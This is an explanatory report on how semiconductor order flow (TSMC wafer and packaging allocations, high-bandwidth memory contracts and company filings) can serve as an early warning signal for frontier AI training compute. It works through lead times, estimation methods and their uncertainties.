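# Semiconductor Order Flow as an Early Warning Signal for Frontier AI Scaling

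## How a chip order becomes a trained AI model

Semiconductor order flow is the set of observable orders, allocations, deposits, contracts and permits that precede working AI hardware. Developers train the largest AI models on chips ordered many months earlier, in buildings whose power supply was arranged even earlier. Analysts use order flow to estimate how much computing power AI developers will have in a year or two, and from that, how large their next models might be. Economists similarly use building permits to anticipate housing construction, but an AI forecast involves more steps, some of them unreliable.

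Compute is the computing power available to or used by AI systems. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the compute used by a training run is measured in total FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing speed, so a site of 100,000 H100e may contain no H100s. A training run is one run of the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit data. Developers do many smaller experimental runs before the final training run, which produces the model they release.

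### Why developers keep adding compute

Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Researchers score its predictions by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over many tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 0.9 scores 0.11. The second stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever earned a good score.

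For years, larger pretraining runs brought gains so regular that researchers spoke of scaling laws. Press reports in late 2024 said companies were losing faith in the returns, and many people found OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointing when it appeared in February 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, has now published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Raschka reads the curve as evidence that pretraining still produces gains. Pachocki argues that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. If he is right, using more compute to train the predictor improves everything developers build on it.

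Post-training also takes compute. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, though more compute for initial training still helps. They also noted that developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data center investment, which they interpreted as a bet that compute will remain important.

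Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Better chips roughly explain the gap. The performance that a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023, and 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2. Developers have to cover the rest by spending more, and spending on that scale can be detected.

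### From the fab to the released model

Chip production starts with contractors such as Taiwan's United Integrated Services, which build and equip factories called fabs. ASML of the Netherlands supplies the lithography machines that print circuit patterns, Applied Materials of the United States supplies other tools, and Taiwan's Favite supplies testing equipment.

Most companies whose names are on AI chips own no chip factories, or fabs. Nvidia describes its strategy as "fabless" in its annual filing for fiscal 2026, meaning that it designs chips and contracts out their fabrication, packaging, assembly and testing. Its main foundry, or contract chipmaker, is TSMC of Taiwan, which turns silicon discs into advanced logic wafers (those made with processes of 5 nanometres or below). These are then cut into the dies that do the computing. An order can also reach TSMC through an intermediary. Google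 designs the overall architecture of its AI chip, the TPU, but Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, as Epoch AI explains in its notes on chip estimates. A rise in Google's demand may therefore show up first in Broadcom's figures.

A logic die needs fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips. TSMC then joins the die and the HBM stacks in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. A finished chip requires the die, memory and packaging, so whichever is scarcest limits how many chips the industry can make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how this constraint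 moved from packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 to memory later in 2025.

Next the packaged chips go into modules and trays, along with power supplies and cooling parts from firms such as Gigabyte and Cooler Master. Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron, Wiwynn and Quanta assemble these into servers. For Nvidia's Blackwell generation, they usually ship a whole rack containing 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors.

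The servers need a building with power, and a cloud company, a specialist data center firm or the AI developer itself has to start work on it long before they arrive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a build time of about two years for a one-gigawatt site. A gigawatt is enough electricity for roughly a million American homes. Once technicians have installed and connected the racks, the developer can use them for experiments, for serving customers or for a final training run. After that run, the developer trains the model further, tests its safety and releases it.

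### How far ahead each signal runs

Order flow exists because companies at each step make commitments before the next step can begin. Nvidia tells investors that in periods of growth it may place non-cancellable orders further ahead than usual, pay premiums, or put down deposits to secure supply. Such commitments appear in accounts and suppliers' statements well before any server is built.

*Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data*, a 2026 guide by Taipei journalist Tim Culpan in his newsletter Culpium, gives rule-of-thumb lags between each stage of the sequence and the day the finished product is available. The months and stages below are Culpan's. The right-hand column adds the paperwork that normally has to exist before each stage can start.

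| Months before the finished product is available | Stage | Orders and contracts that come earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Construction of the fab begins | Chipmakers' building contracts |
| 24 | Equipment moves in | Orders for chipmaking tools |
| 12–18 | Chip production starts | Foundry wafer allocations; chip designers' purchase commitments |
| 6–12 | Packaged chip; passive and other components | CoWoS allocations; HBM contracts |
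| 3–6 | Module assembly | Orders for trays, power supplies and cooling |
| 0–6 | Final assembly | Cloud companies' server orders |

Data center permits and gas turbine reservations have no row because Culpan's timeline covers the hardware but not data center construction. Both happen in parallel with the hardware steps. With a two-year build, the permits for a gigawatt site come at about the same time as the tools arrive in the fab. A developer that plans to generate its own power has to secure turbines before the site can run, so those reservations also come early.

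Each lag is best read as a minimum warning time, because the order for a step comes before the step. The figures are also approximate. Culpan says that exceptions are easy to find and that new products can take much longer, because every supplier is still learning to make them. Foundries measure the manufacturing steps in weeks, and much of the remaining time is waiting and coordination.

Culpan's timeline also ends at the finished server. The owner still has to install the machines and train the model, though Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. If training takes nine months, on top of the 12 to 18 months between chip production and finished server, a wafer can enter production about two years before the release of a model trained on its chips.

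Economists call an indicator leading if it moves before the thing they want to predict, coincident if it moves at the same time, and lagging if it moves afterwards. The same indicator can be all three, depending on the target. Nvidia's quarterly revenue lags the start of chip production, roughly coincides with deliveries, and leads the training runs that will use those chips. An estimate of the compute used to train a released model lags all three events.

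Every listed company in Taiwan must publish its monthly sales by the 10th of the following month, so the March figures reveal first-quarter revenue well before the official results. Culpan regards the monthly figures as the best leading indicator of global technology demand, and in April 2026 he launched a monthly index of Taiwanese AI suppliers. But sales record work the company has already done. Equipment makers' revenue, for instance, reflects deliveries and completed contract milestones, as Culpium's *CASCI Data Points to Massive AI Capacity Ramp* notes. Sales therefore lead only activity further down the supply chain. The orders behind them give earlier warning, but customers can inflate, delay or cancel an order, and orders swing more widely than final demand, increasingly so further up the chain (the bullwhip effect). Sales can also mislead, since a shipped product may sit in a warehouse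 and Taiwan's monthly figures do not track inventory directly.

### Four things one might forecast

People who say that chip orders predict AI scaling may mean that orders predict the world's stock of AI compute, the size of the largest single site, the size of the largest training run, or what the resulting model can do. Orders are a weaker signal for each of these than for the one before, because each step depends on another decision about how to use the chips.

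The world's stock of AI chips is the quantity most closely tied to chip orders. Every AI chip needs logic wafers, memory and packaging, and a chip designer that has paid for all three has little reason to leave them unassembled. Even so, outsiders have to estimate the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public estimate, which for Nvidia divides revenue by estimated prices. This method can be checked against the figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for shipments outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips against his 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips against his 3 million. An error of around 15% on one generation is tolerable when the quantity of interest, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, is growing 2.5 times a year.

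It is hard to tell from chip orders alone where the chips will end up. Most of the information about the largest site comes from permits, turbine reservations and satellite images, and a construction delay can make the forecast wrong even when the chips arrive on time. The largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at an estimated 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, and it can make this forecast because large buildings are hard to hide. The record capacity for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

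The size of the largest training run is much less closely tied to the world's total AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of that total in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so it could rise quickly without a larger run, and a larger run could happen without a quick rise in the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would tie their growth more directly to chip production. Developers also divide their compute among research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Nvidia (2026) told its shareholders that inference had overtaken training as the dominant workload.

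Chip purchases can be a misleading guide to the size of training runs. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, in a period when OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion a year to about $9 billion. OpenAI had the chips but chose to use them differently. Forecasts based on purchases are also hard to check afterwards because developers disclose so little. As late as July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, but larger runs may well have gone uncounted.

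A model's capabilities are the result furthest removed from chip orders. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published loss figures, which measure how well each model predicts a sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The computing power of chips sold worldwide has grown at about 2.5 times a year since 2024 with no such break, so someone watching only the supply chain would have had no warning. Loss is also an incomplete measure because it leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the faster fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods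 or data. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP.

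## Foundry wafer and packaging allocations

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, by analysts' estimates, and CoWoS is its own packaging process. When customers want more than it can produce, TSMC decides how much each gets, which limits how many AI chips each designer can sell the following year. Outsiders do not see these allocations, so they infer them from TSMC's revenue, what its equipment suppliers tell reporters, and leaks.

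### How TSMC divides scarce capacity

In the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei says that developing a new process, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years. He also says that TSMC plans with its customers' customers, mostly cloud providers, as well as with the chip designers. By October, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a transcript of the next call, TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction progress and power supply at American data centers. TSMC has good reason to check the demand behind its customers' orders, because overbuilding would leave it with idle factories, but Wei also has good reason to sound confident in front of investors.

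TSMC can adjust its capacity only slightly within a year. New tools need cleanroom space, and *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), forecasts that TSMC will have too little of it to meet demand for the next two years. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work and sharing work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. The report also forecasts that the 3 nm lines will run above 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. At that level of use, one customer can get more wafers only if another gets fewer.

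Chiam and colleagues called TSMC a "kingmaker" and judged that in 2026 it was putting AI customers ahead of consumer electronics. AI dies bring in more money because they are larger and need more elaborate packaging, and the big AI developers have committed to buying compute for several years. TSMC may also ration partly by price, since Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible rise for packaging. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, cites supply-chain sources who say that Nvidia and Apple still dominate both wafers and packaging, and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, has recently gained 3 nm capacity.

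### What becomes public

| Information | When it appears | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's total revenue | Monthly, by the 10th | Company figure, unaudited |
| Revenue by process node (chip generation) | Quarterly, about two weeks after the quarter ends | Company figure; only the annual accounts get a full audit |
| Capital budget | Quarterly | Company plan, open to revision |
| Orders for packaging equipment | Irregularly | Trade press, usually citing unnamed suppliers |
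| CoWoS capacity | Irregularly | Analyst and trade-press estimates; TSMC publishes no figure |
| Each customer's bookings | Irregularly | Analyst estimates and rumor |

TSMC's monthly sales figure is prompt and reliable but contains little detail. Its August announcement (TSMC, 2026) gave one total, NT$514.81 billion, with growth rates and a running sum for the year, but no breakdown by process or customer. On October 8, 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*, added three such totals and reported third-quarter revenue of NT$1,494.24 billion, about 2.3% above the average forecast of 19 analysts. The results a week later had the same total.

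Exchange rates and the timing of Lunar New Year can distort revenue growth rates. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reports that third-quarter revenue grew 50.9% in Taiwan dollars and 41.2% in US dollars, so almost ten points of the growth came from the exchange rate. Lunar New Year moves between January and February, which affects year-on-year comparisons for both months. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) shows January up 36.8% on a year earlier and February up only 22.2%. Culpium recommends adding the two months together, which gives growth of about 30%.

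TSMC's total revenue combines AI chips with everything else it makes. October 2026 revenue was a monthly record of NT$586.89 billion, a little over a third of TSMC's forecast for the whole quarter. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026) attributes the record to seasonal iPhone orders as well as AI. Quarterly revenue splits by node and product type help separate out AI demand, but the high-performance computing category, which made up 68% of third-quarter revenue, also includes ordinary processors and networking chips.

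Equipment orders give earlier warning. TSMC expects to spend $60–64 billion on capital investment in 2026 and to put 10–20% of it, or $6–13 billion, into packaging, testing, mask making and other items. That range is too wide to yield a packaging forecast. Equipment suppliers know more. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reported in July that TSMC had given them a forecast of its 2027 equipment needs early in the year, and that it was much larger than before. But Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, found that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide the orders among them, and that delivery takes at least seven to nine months. A tool ordered that July could not arrive before about February 2027, so TSMC's packaging capacity for the end of 2026 was already mostly settled in July.

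Reports of individual customers' bookings are the most tempting evidence on allocations and the least reliable. For example, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate for 2027 that neither TSMC, AMD, nor Nvidia has published. Bookings also change after they leak, and leaks are sometimes misread. When reports of cuts to CoWoS orders appeared in January 2025, it was unclear whether the leaked information had been misread.

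### From chip sales back to wafers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it estimates the share of advanced wafers, packaging and HBM that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The estimates start from chips that companies have already sold, so they don't rely on leaked bookings.

Epoch AI starts with the number of each type of chip sold in a quarter, from its chip sales dataset, and estimates when those chips used each input. For logic, it uses the day the finished wafer leaves the fab, about 10 weeks before the chip is sold. This lag doesn't include the time the wafer spends in the fab. Because a quarter has 13 weeks, Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the wafers (77%) to the previous quarter and 3/13 to the quarter of sale. For packaging, the lag is about 8 weeks, so it assigns two-thirds to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of sale.

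Some chips have used up wafers and packaging without appearing in sales, so Epoch AI adds inventory to its estimate. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of this to AI chips, in line with their share of revenue, and divides by the cost of making one chip, since accounts record inventory at cost. Its central assumption is that 70% of the unfinished chips had reached packaging. It also adds chips that could not be sold because of export controls. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 chips, which it had designed for the Chinese market, and Epoch AI converts this to 600,000–700,000 units. Independent reports gave the same range, which is a useful check on the cost estimates. Google and Amazon leave finished chips with their manufacturing partners, so Epoch AI extrapolates from their recent production instead of using their balance sheets.

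With the number of chips in hand, two formulas turn them into wafers:

- Logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Yield is the fraction of dies or packages that pass testing, typically 50–85% for dies at advanced nodes. Packaging yield belongs in both formulas because the logic die in a failed package is lost too.

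The last step is to divide by total supply. For logic, Epoch AI estimates this total by dividing TSMC's revenue from a node by an estimated price per wafer, then by TSMC's market share. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's 3 nm revenue was $8.01 billion, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Dividing by its 90% market share gives roughly 445,000 wafers worldwide. Epoch AI has no comparable data for packaging, so it takes year-end capacity figures from trade publications and draws a straight line between them. To reflect the uncertainty, it runs the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle 90% of the results.

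Its 3 nm count can be compared with one from SemiAnalysis.

| 2025 quarter | Epoch AI, TSMC 3 nm wafers | SemiAnalysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% |

Epoch AI's figure is higher every time, which looks more like a slightly wrong price than random error. The two counts would agree at average prices between about $20,800 and $22,700 a wafer, and Epoch AI suspects that its fixed price of $20,000 is too low in some quarters. Differences of this size hardly matter for the level of output, but they matter more for growth, which an early warning depends on. Between the first quarter and the last, 3 nm output rose 64% on Epoch AI's count and 79% on SemiAnalysis's.

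Epoch AI's packaging estimates are also close to outside ones. JP Morgan put Nvidia's 2024 CoWoS use at 192,000 wafers, against Epoch AI's 187,000. The estimates differ more for Google in 2025 (96,000 against 81,000), perhaps because JP Morgan counts everything that passes through Broadcom. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, since many analysts probably read the same trade reports.

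In a shorter article, Epoch AI found that the four designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The fuller *Methodology* gives 87% and 10%. Most of the difference comes from the assumed total supply. The article assumes that logic wafers are fabricated 16 weeks before the chips ship, so it compares the same chips with an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2–3.5 million wafers instead of about 3.8 million. The four designers used roughly 400,000 logic wafers in both estimates.

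The quarterly figures are less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in late 2024 and 99% in early 2025, then 83–86% as TSMC expanded. In many of its simulations for the first quarter of 2025, they use more packaging than existed. The rest of the supply, which the dataset labels "Other", combines idle capacity, error and the chips of companies Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, so it does not measure spare capacity.

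### What a month of packaging produces

A forecaster who has only a report of future capacity has to reverse Epoch AI's calculation and convert wafers to chips. Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer by laying out a chip's logic dies and HBM stacks in a rectangle and counting how many such rectangles fit on a round 300 mm wafer. Nvidia's B300, the later version of its Blackwell chip, has two logic dies of around 800 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks measuring 11 by 11 mm each. With small gaps, these fill a rectangle of about 54 by 55 mm, and a wafer holds 15 to 17 such rectangles, depending on the exact gaps.

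Epoch AI assumes yields of 95–99% for the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat lower yields for the version Blackwell uses. The newest report, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), puts yield above 98%. At 16 packages per wafer and a cautious 95% yield, one wafer produces 15.2 good chips. A B300 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so each wafer provides about 38 H100e.

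The larger uncertainty is how many wafers there will be. Epoch AI's table gives 90,000–110,000 a month for the end of 2026. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) summarizes the DIGITIMES report. It said in July that TSMC had originally planned 110,000 but would pass 130,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), relaying the Taiwanese site TechNews, also gives 130,000.

| Capacity at end of 2026 (wafers a month) | Estimate | B300 chips a month | H100e a month |
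|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | Epoch AI, low | 1.4 million | 3.4 million |
| 110,000 | Epoch AI, high | 1.7 million | 4.2 million |
| 130,000 | Eastmoney; AsiaAI.FYI | 2.0 million | 4.9 million |

The highest reported figure is 44% above the lowest. The computing power of chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, so a forecaster who picked the wrong report could be off by about five months of growth. A yield of 98% instead of 95% would add only 3%, and a packing count of 15 or 17 would change the result by 6%. The choice of chip matters much more. About 28 of the smaller H100 packages fit on a wafer, so at 97% yield a wafer of H100s provides only about 27 H100e.

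These figures are upper limits because they assume that TSMC fills every slot with B300s and has enough logic dies and memory to do so. They also describe December, not the average for the year. If capacity rose in a straight line from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 a year later, TSMC would package about 1.2 million wafers in 2026. Multiplying 130,000 by 12 would give 1.56 million, which is 30% too high.

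Forecasts for later years are even less precise. Eastmoney puts the low end of TSMC's 2027 target at about 200,000 a month and says optimists expect 240,000–260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI forecasts 260,000 in 2028.

### Where AI is the main buyer

A wafer or packaging figure is informative about AI only as far as AI chips account for it. If AI chips make up a share *s* of output, AI demand grows by *a* and all other demand grows by *b*, total output grows by *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*. Suppose AI demand doubles while all other demand falls by 10%. If AI chips start at 10% of wafers, the total rises by 1% and the doubling is almost invisible. If they start at 60%, the total rises by 56%.

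In 2025, CoWoS was a much better signal than 3 nm wafer output. Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined, so a rise in TSMC's 3 nm output could have come from iPhones alone. TSMC's total wafer shipments are an even weaker signal. They fell 3% in the fourth quarter of 2025, to just under 4 million, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), while Epoch AI estimates that 3 nm output rose by a fifth.

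AI chips have since moved to 3 nm. Nvidia is moving from a 4 nm-class process for Blackwell to 3 nm for its successor, Rubin, and Google's and Amazon's new chips also use 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, including ordinary processors and networking chips for AI servers. If that is roughly right, 3 nm revenue is turning from a poor signal into a good one, and TSMC reports it in its own accounts, so it doesn't rely on unnamed suppliers.

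| Share of TSMC's wafer revenue | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | – | – | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm | 23% | 28% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm (including 4 nm) | 37% | 35% | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 14% | 14% | 11% | 10% |

Because total revenue also grew, 3 nm revenue roughly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, assuming wafers made up the same share of TSMC's sales in both periods. Revenue from 5 nm grew by only about 7%. TSMC has been converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm and AI chips have been moving with them, so someone tracking 5 nm because Blackwell uses it might mistake this shift for a slowdown in AI. At 2 nm, the risk is mistaking phone demand for AI demand. Early growth there probably owes a lot to phones, since Apple's iPhone 18 Pro uses a 2 nm chip, although AMD's next AI chip will also use 2 nm dies.

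Weak phone sales can increase the supply of AI chips by freeing wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 smartphone wafers planned for 3 nm in 2026 to AI chips would allow about 0.7 million more Rubin chips, or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, if there is enough memory and packaging. That is about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer.

TSMC's CoWoS capacity is becoming a slightly worse signal of AI scaling. Morgan Stanley's estimate of a larger AMD share rests on demand for processors to run AI agents, which are not accelerators and would take up packaging capacity while adding little training compute. TSMC's capacity also misses part of the AI chip supply, because Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's rival packaging process to varying degrees and Nvidia has sent some work to the packaging firm Amkor.

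Sources disagree on how scarce packaging still is. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought that CoWoS was easing and that 3 nm wafers had become the tighter limit. In July, Wei described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026), and in September Chen still described 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS as in short supply. Both views may be correct, since TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make. A report of more CoWoS capacity should count for less when there is no matching increase at 3 nm.

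TSMC plans to start volume production at a new 3 nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027, at its second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027, at another Tainan fab in the first half of 2028, and at a fab in Japan in 2028. If Culpan's lag of 12 to 18 months holds, servers using wafers from the first Tainan fab would be ready in 2028.

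## Memory contracts and purchase commitments

Memory makers disclose far more about their contracts than TSMC does about its allocations. Listed companies further down the supply chain also publish their spending commitments for components, buildings and rented computing power. Nearly all of these figures are in dollars, and many cover five years or more. A forecaster has to work out what each commitment would buy, when the purchase would arrive, and whether the buyer could back out.

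### How memory makers sell HBM

Buyers and memory makers agree on HBM volumes and prices once a year, for the year ahead. On October 28, 2026, SK Hynix said it had finished these talks for 2027 with its main customers (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). It gave neither volumes nor prices, so outsiders know that next year's supply has buyers but not how large it is. If chips go on sale eight weeks after packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, the 2027 talks cover chips that will go on sale until about the end of February 2028.

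Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have recently added much longer contracts. 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, compared them in August and found that all three now favor terms of about five years, up from three years in 2025. The SK Hynix figures below are newer and come from 권 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

| Maker | Length | Coverage | What holds the buyer to it |
|---|---|---|---|
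| Samsung | Five years, with a year added every year | 60–70% of memory and flash storage capacity (planned) | Prepayments, about a quarter already received |
| SK Hynix | Usually five years | 14 customers; over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | Deposits and other terms that vary by customer |
| Micron | Mostly 2026–2030 | 16 contracts, of which 14 have minimums totalling about $100 billion | Take-or-pay clauses; $18 billion in cash deposits |

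Under a take-or-pay clause, the customer owes a minimum payment even if it takes no delivery. The contracts commit buyers to volumes, but the two sides renegotiate prices every year or half-year, often with a floor or a limit on how far prices can move. The contracts also cover ordinary memory and flash storage, and Micron's customers include General Motors, so its $100 billion in contracts, or roughly $20 billion a year, is not a measure of AI demand.

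Some buyers also help pay for factories. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to fund new production lines for SK Hynix and buy the ASML lithography machines for them. Nvidia announced in November that it had signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to support extra capacity for substrates, the small boards on which chip packages sit. A buyer that pays for a factory expects the shortage to last at least until it is built, so these deals can signal demand further ahead than an ordinary order.

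In June, Nvidia signed a supply agreement with SK Hynix for two years or more. *"돈으로도 못 구한다"…AI가 바꾼 메모리 산업* (박, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which places Google's chip orders, was already working to secure memory for 2029.

SK Hynix argues that the risk of oversupply is limited because it expands only against confirmed demand. It has an interest in saying so, and earlier memory booms ended in gluts. Deposits make inflating an order more expensive than it was under the looser agreements of the past. But the big cloud companies appear to have contracts with more than one maker, and outsiders can't check whether the combined volumes match what they need. Delivery dates are also uncertain. In July SK Hynix said that shipments of some high-value products had slipped into the second half of the year, and 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망*, inferred that these products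 included HBM4, the newest generation.

### From memory spending to computing power

Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI splits the annual totals into quarters by dividing a maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share, and considers the annual totals more reliable than any single quarter's estimate.

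Total spending on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) understated the growth in AI demand. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon bought about 66% of the world's HBM in 2024 and about 90% in 2025. Their spending therefore grew about 2.6-fold, from roughly $12 billion to $32 billion, while the whole market not quite doubled. Most of the difference comes from China, whose purchases collapsed when the US restricted sales.

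The four designers' growth is close to the 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of chips sold, but this match may not last. Memory spending depends on four quantities:

- HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Compute can be estimated only from the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. Memory per chip has changed a lot, and not in proportion to speed.

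| Nvidia chip | HBM (GB) | Peak speed (H100e) | GB per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| H200 | 141 | 1 | 141 |
| B300 | 288 | about 2.5 | about 115 |

The H200 is essentially an H100 with 76% more memory and the same peak speed. The B300 then doubled the memory per chip but raised speed by even more. Someone who knew how many gigabytes Nvidia had bought for B300s, and used the H100's ratio of compute to memory, would have overestimated compute by about 44%. Using the H200's ratio would have given an underestimate of 18%.

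Prices can distort the signal even more. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times that of a year earlier, and its operating margin was 80% (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand*). No memory maker can quadruple its output in a year, so most of that growth must come from price. HBM prices are also rising. SK Hynix says its 2027 terms reflect the higher value of HBM4 and will narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary memory. If HBM spending doubled next year while the price per gigabyte rose 25% and memory per H100e rose 20%, compute would grow by only a third (2 ÷ 1.25 ÷ 1.2 = 1.33).

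Purchase quantities can also mislead about near-term chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. US restrictions on selling HBM to China took effect that month, so the buyers were probably stockpiling. At eight stacks per chip, the shipments would be enough for 875,000 chips, but those chips did not appear in the following months because the buyers could use the memory only as fast as they could obtain logic dies and packaging.

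The rush also distorted the global figures. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market grew to $7.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024, then fell 13% to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Without Samsung's December shipments to China, the fourth-quarter figure would be about $6.1 billion, and the market would have grown about 7% in the first quarter. An analyst who saw only the fall might have reported a slowdown just before the four American designers sharply increased their purchases.

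### What company filings disclose

American listed companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter, and a company about to sell shares to the public files a prospectus on Form S-1. Because misleading investors has legal consequences, these filings are more dependable than leaks. They also arrive fairly quickly. For example, Nvidia reported on November 17 for a quarter that ended on October 25. But companies combine many contracts into one figure and rarely disclose the number of chips.

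Nvidia's commitments rose to $390 billion that quarter, and a wider total covering both suppliers and customers reached $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The $390 billion should be compared with Nvidia's costs rather than its revenue, because Nvidia buys at cost and sells at a large markup. Revenue was $115.8 billion and gross margin was 74.8%, so costs were about $29 billion for the quarter. If the $390 billion were all for components, it would cover more than three years of production at that rate, or about 21 months if costs kept doubling every year, as revenue has.

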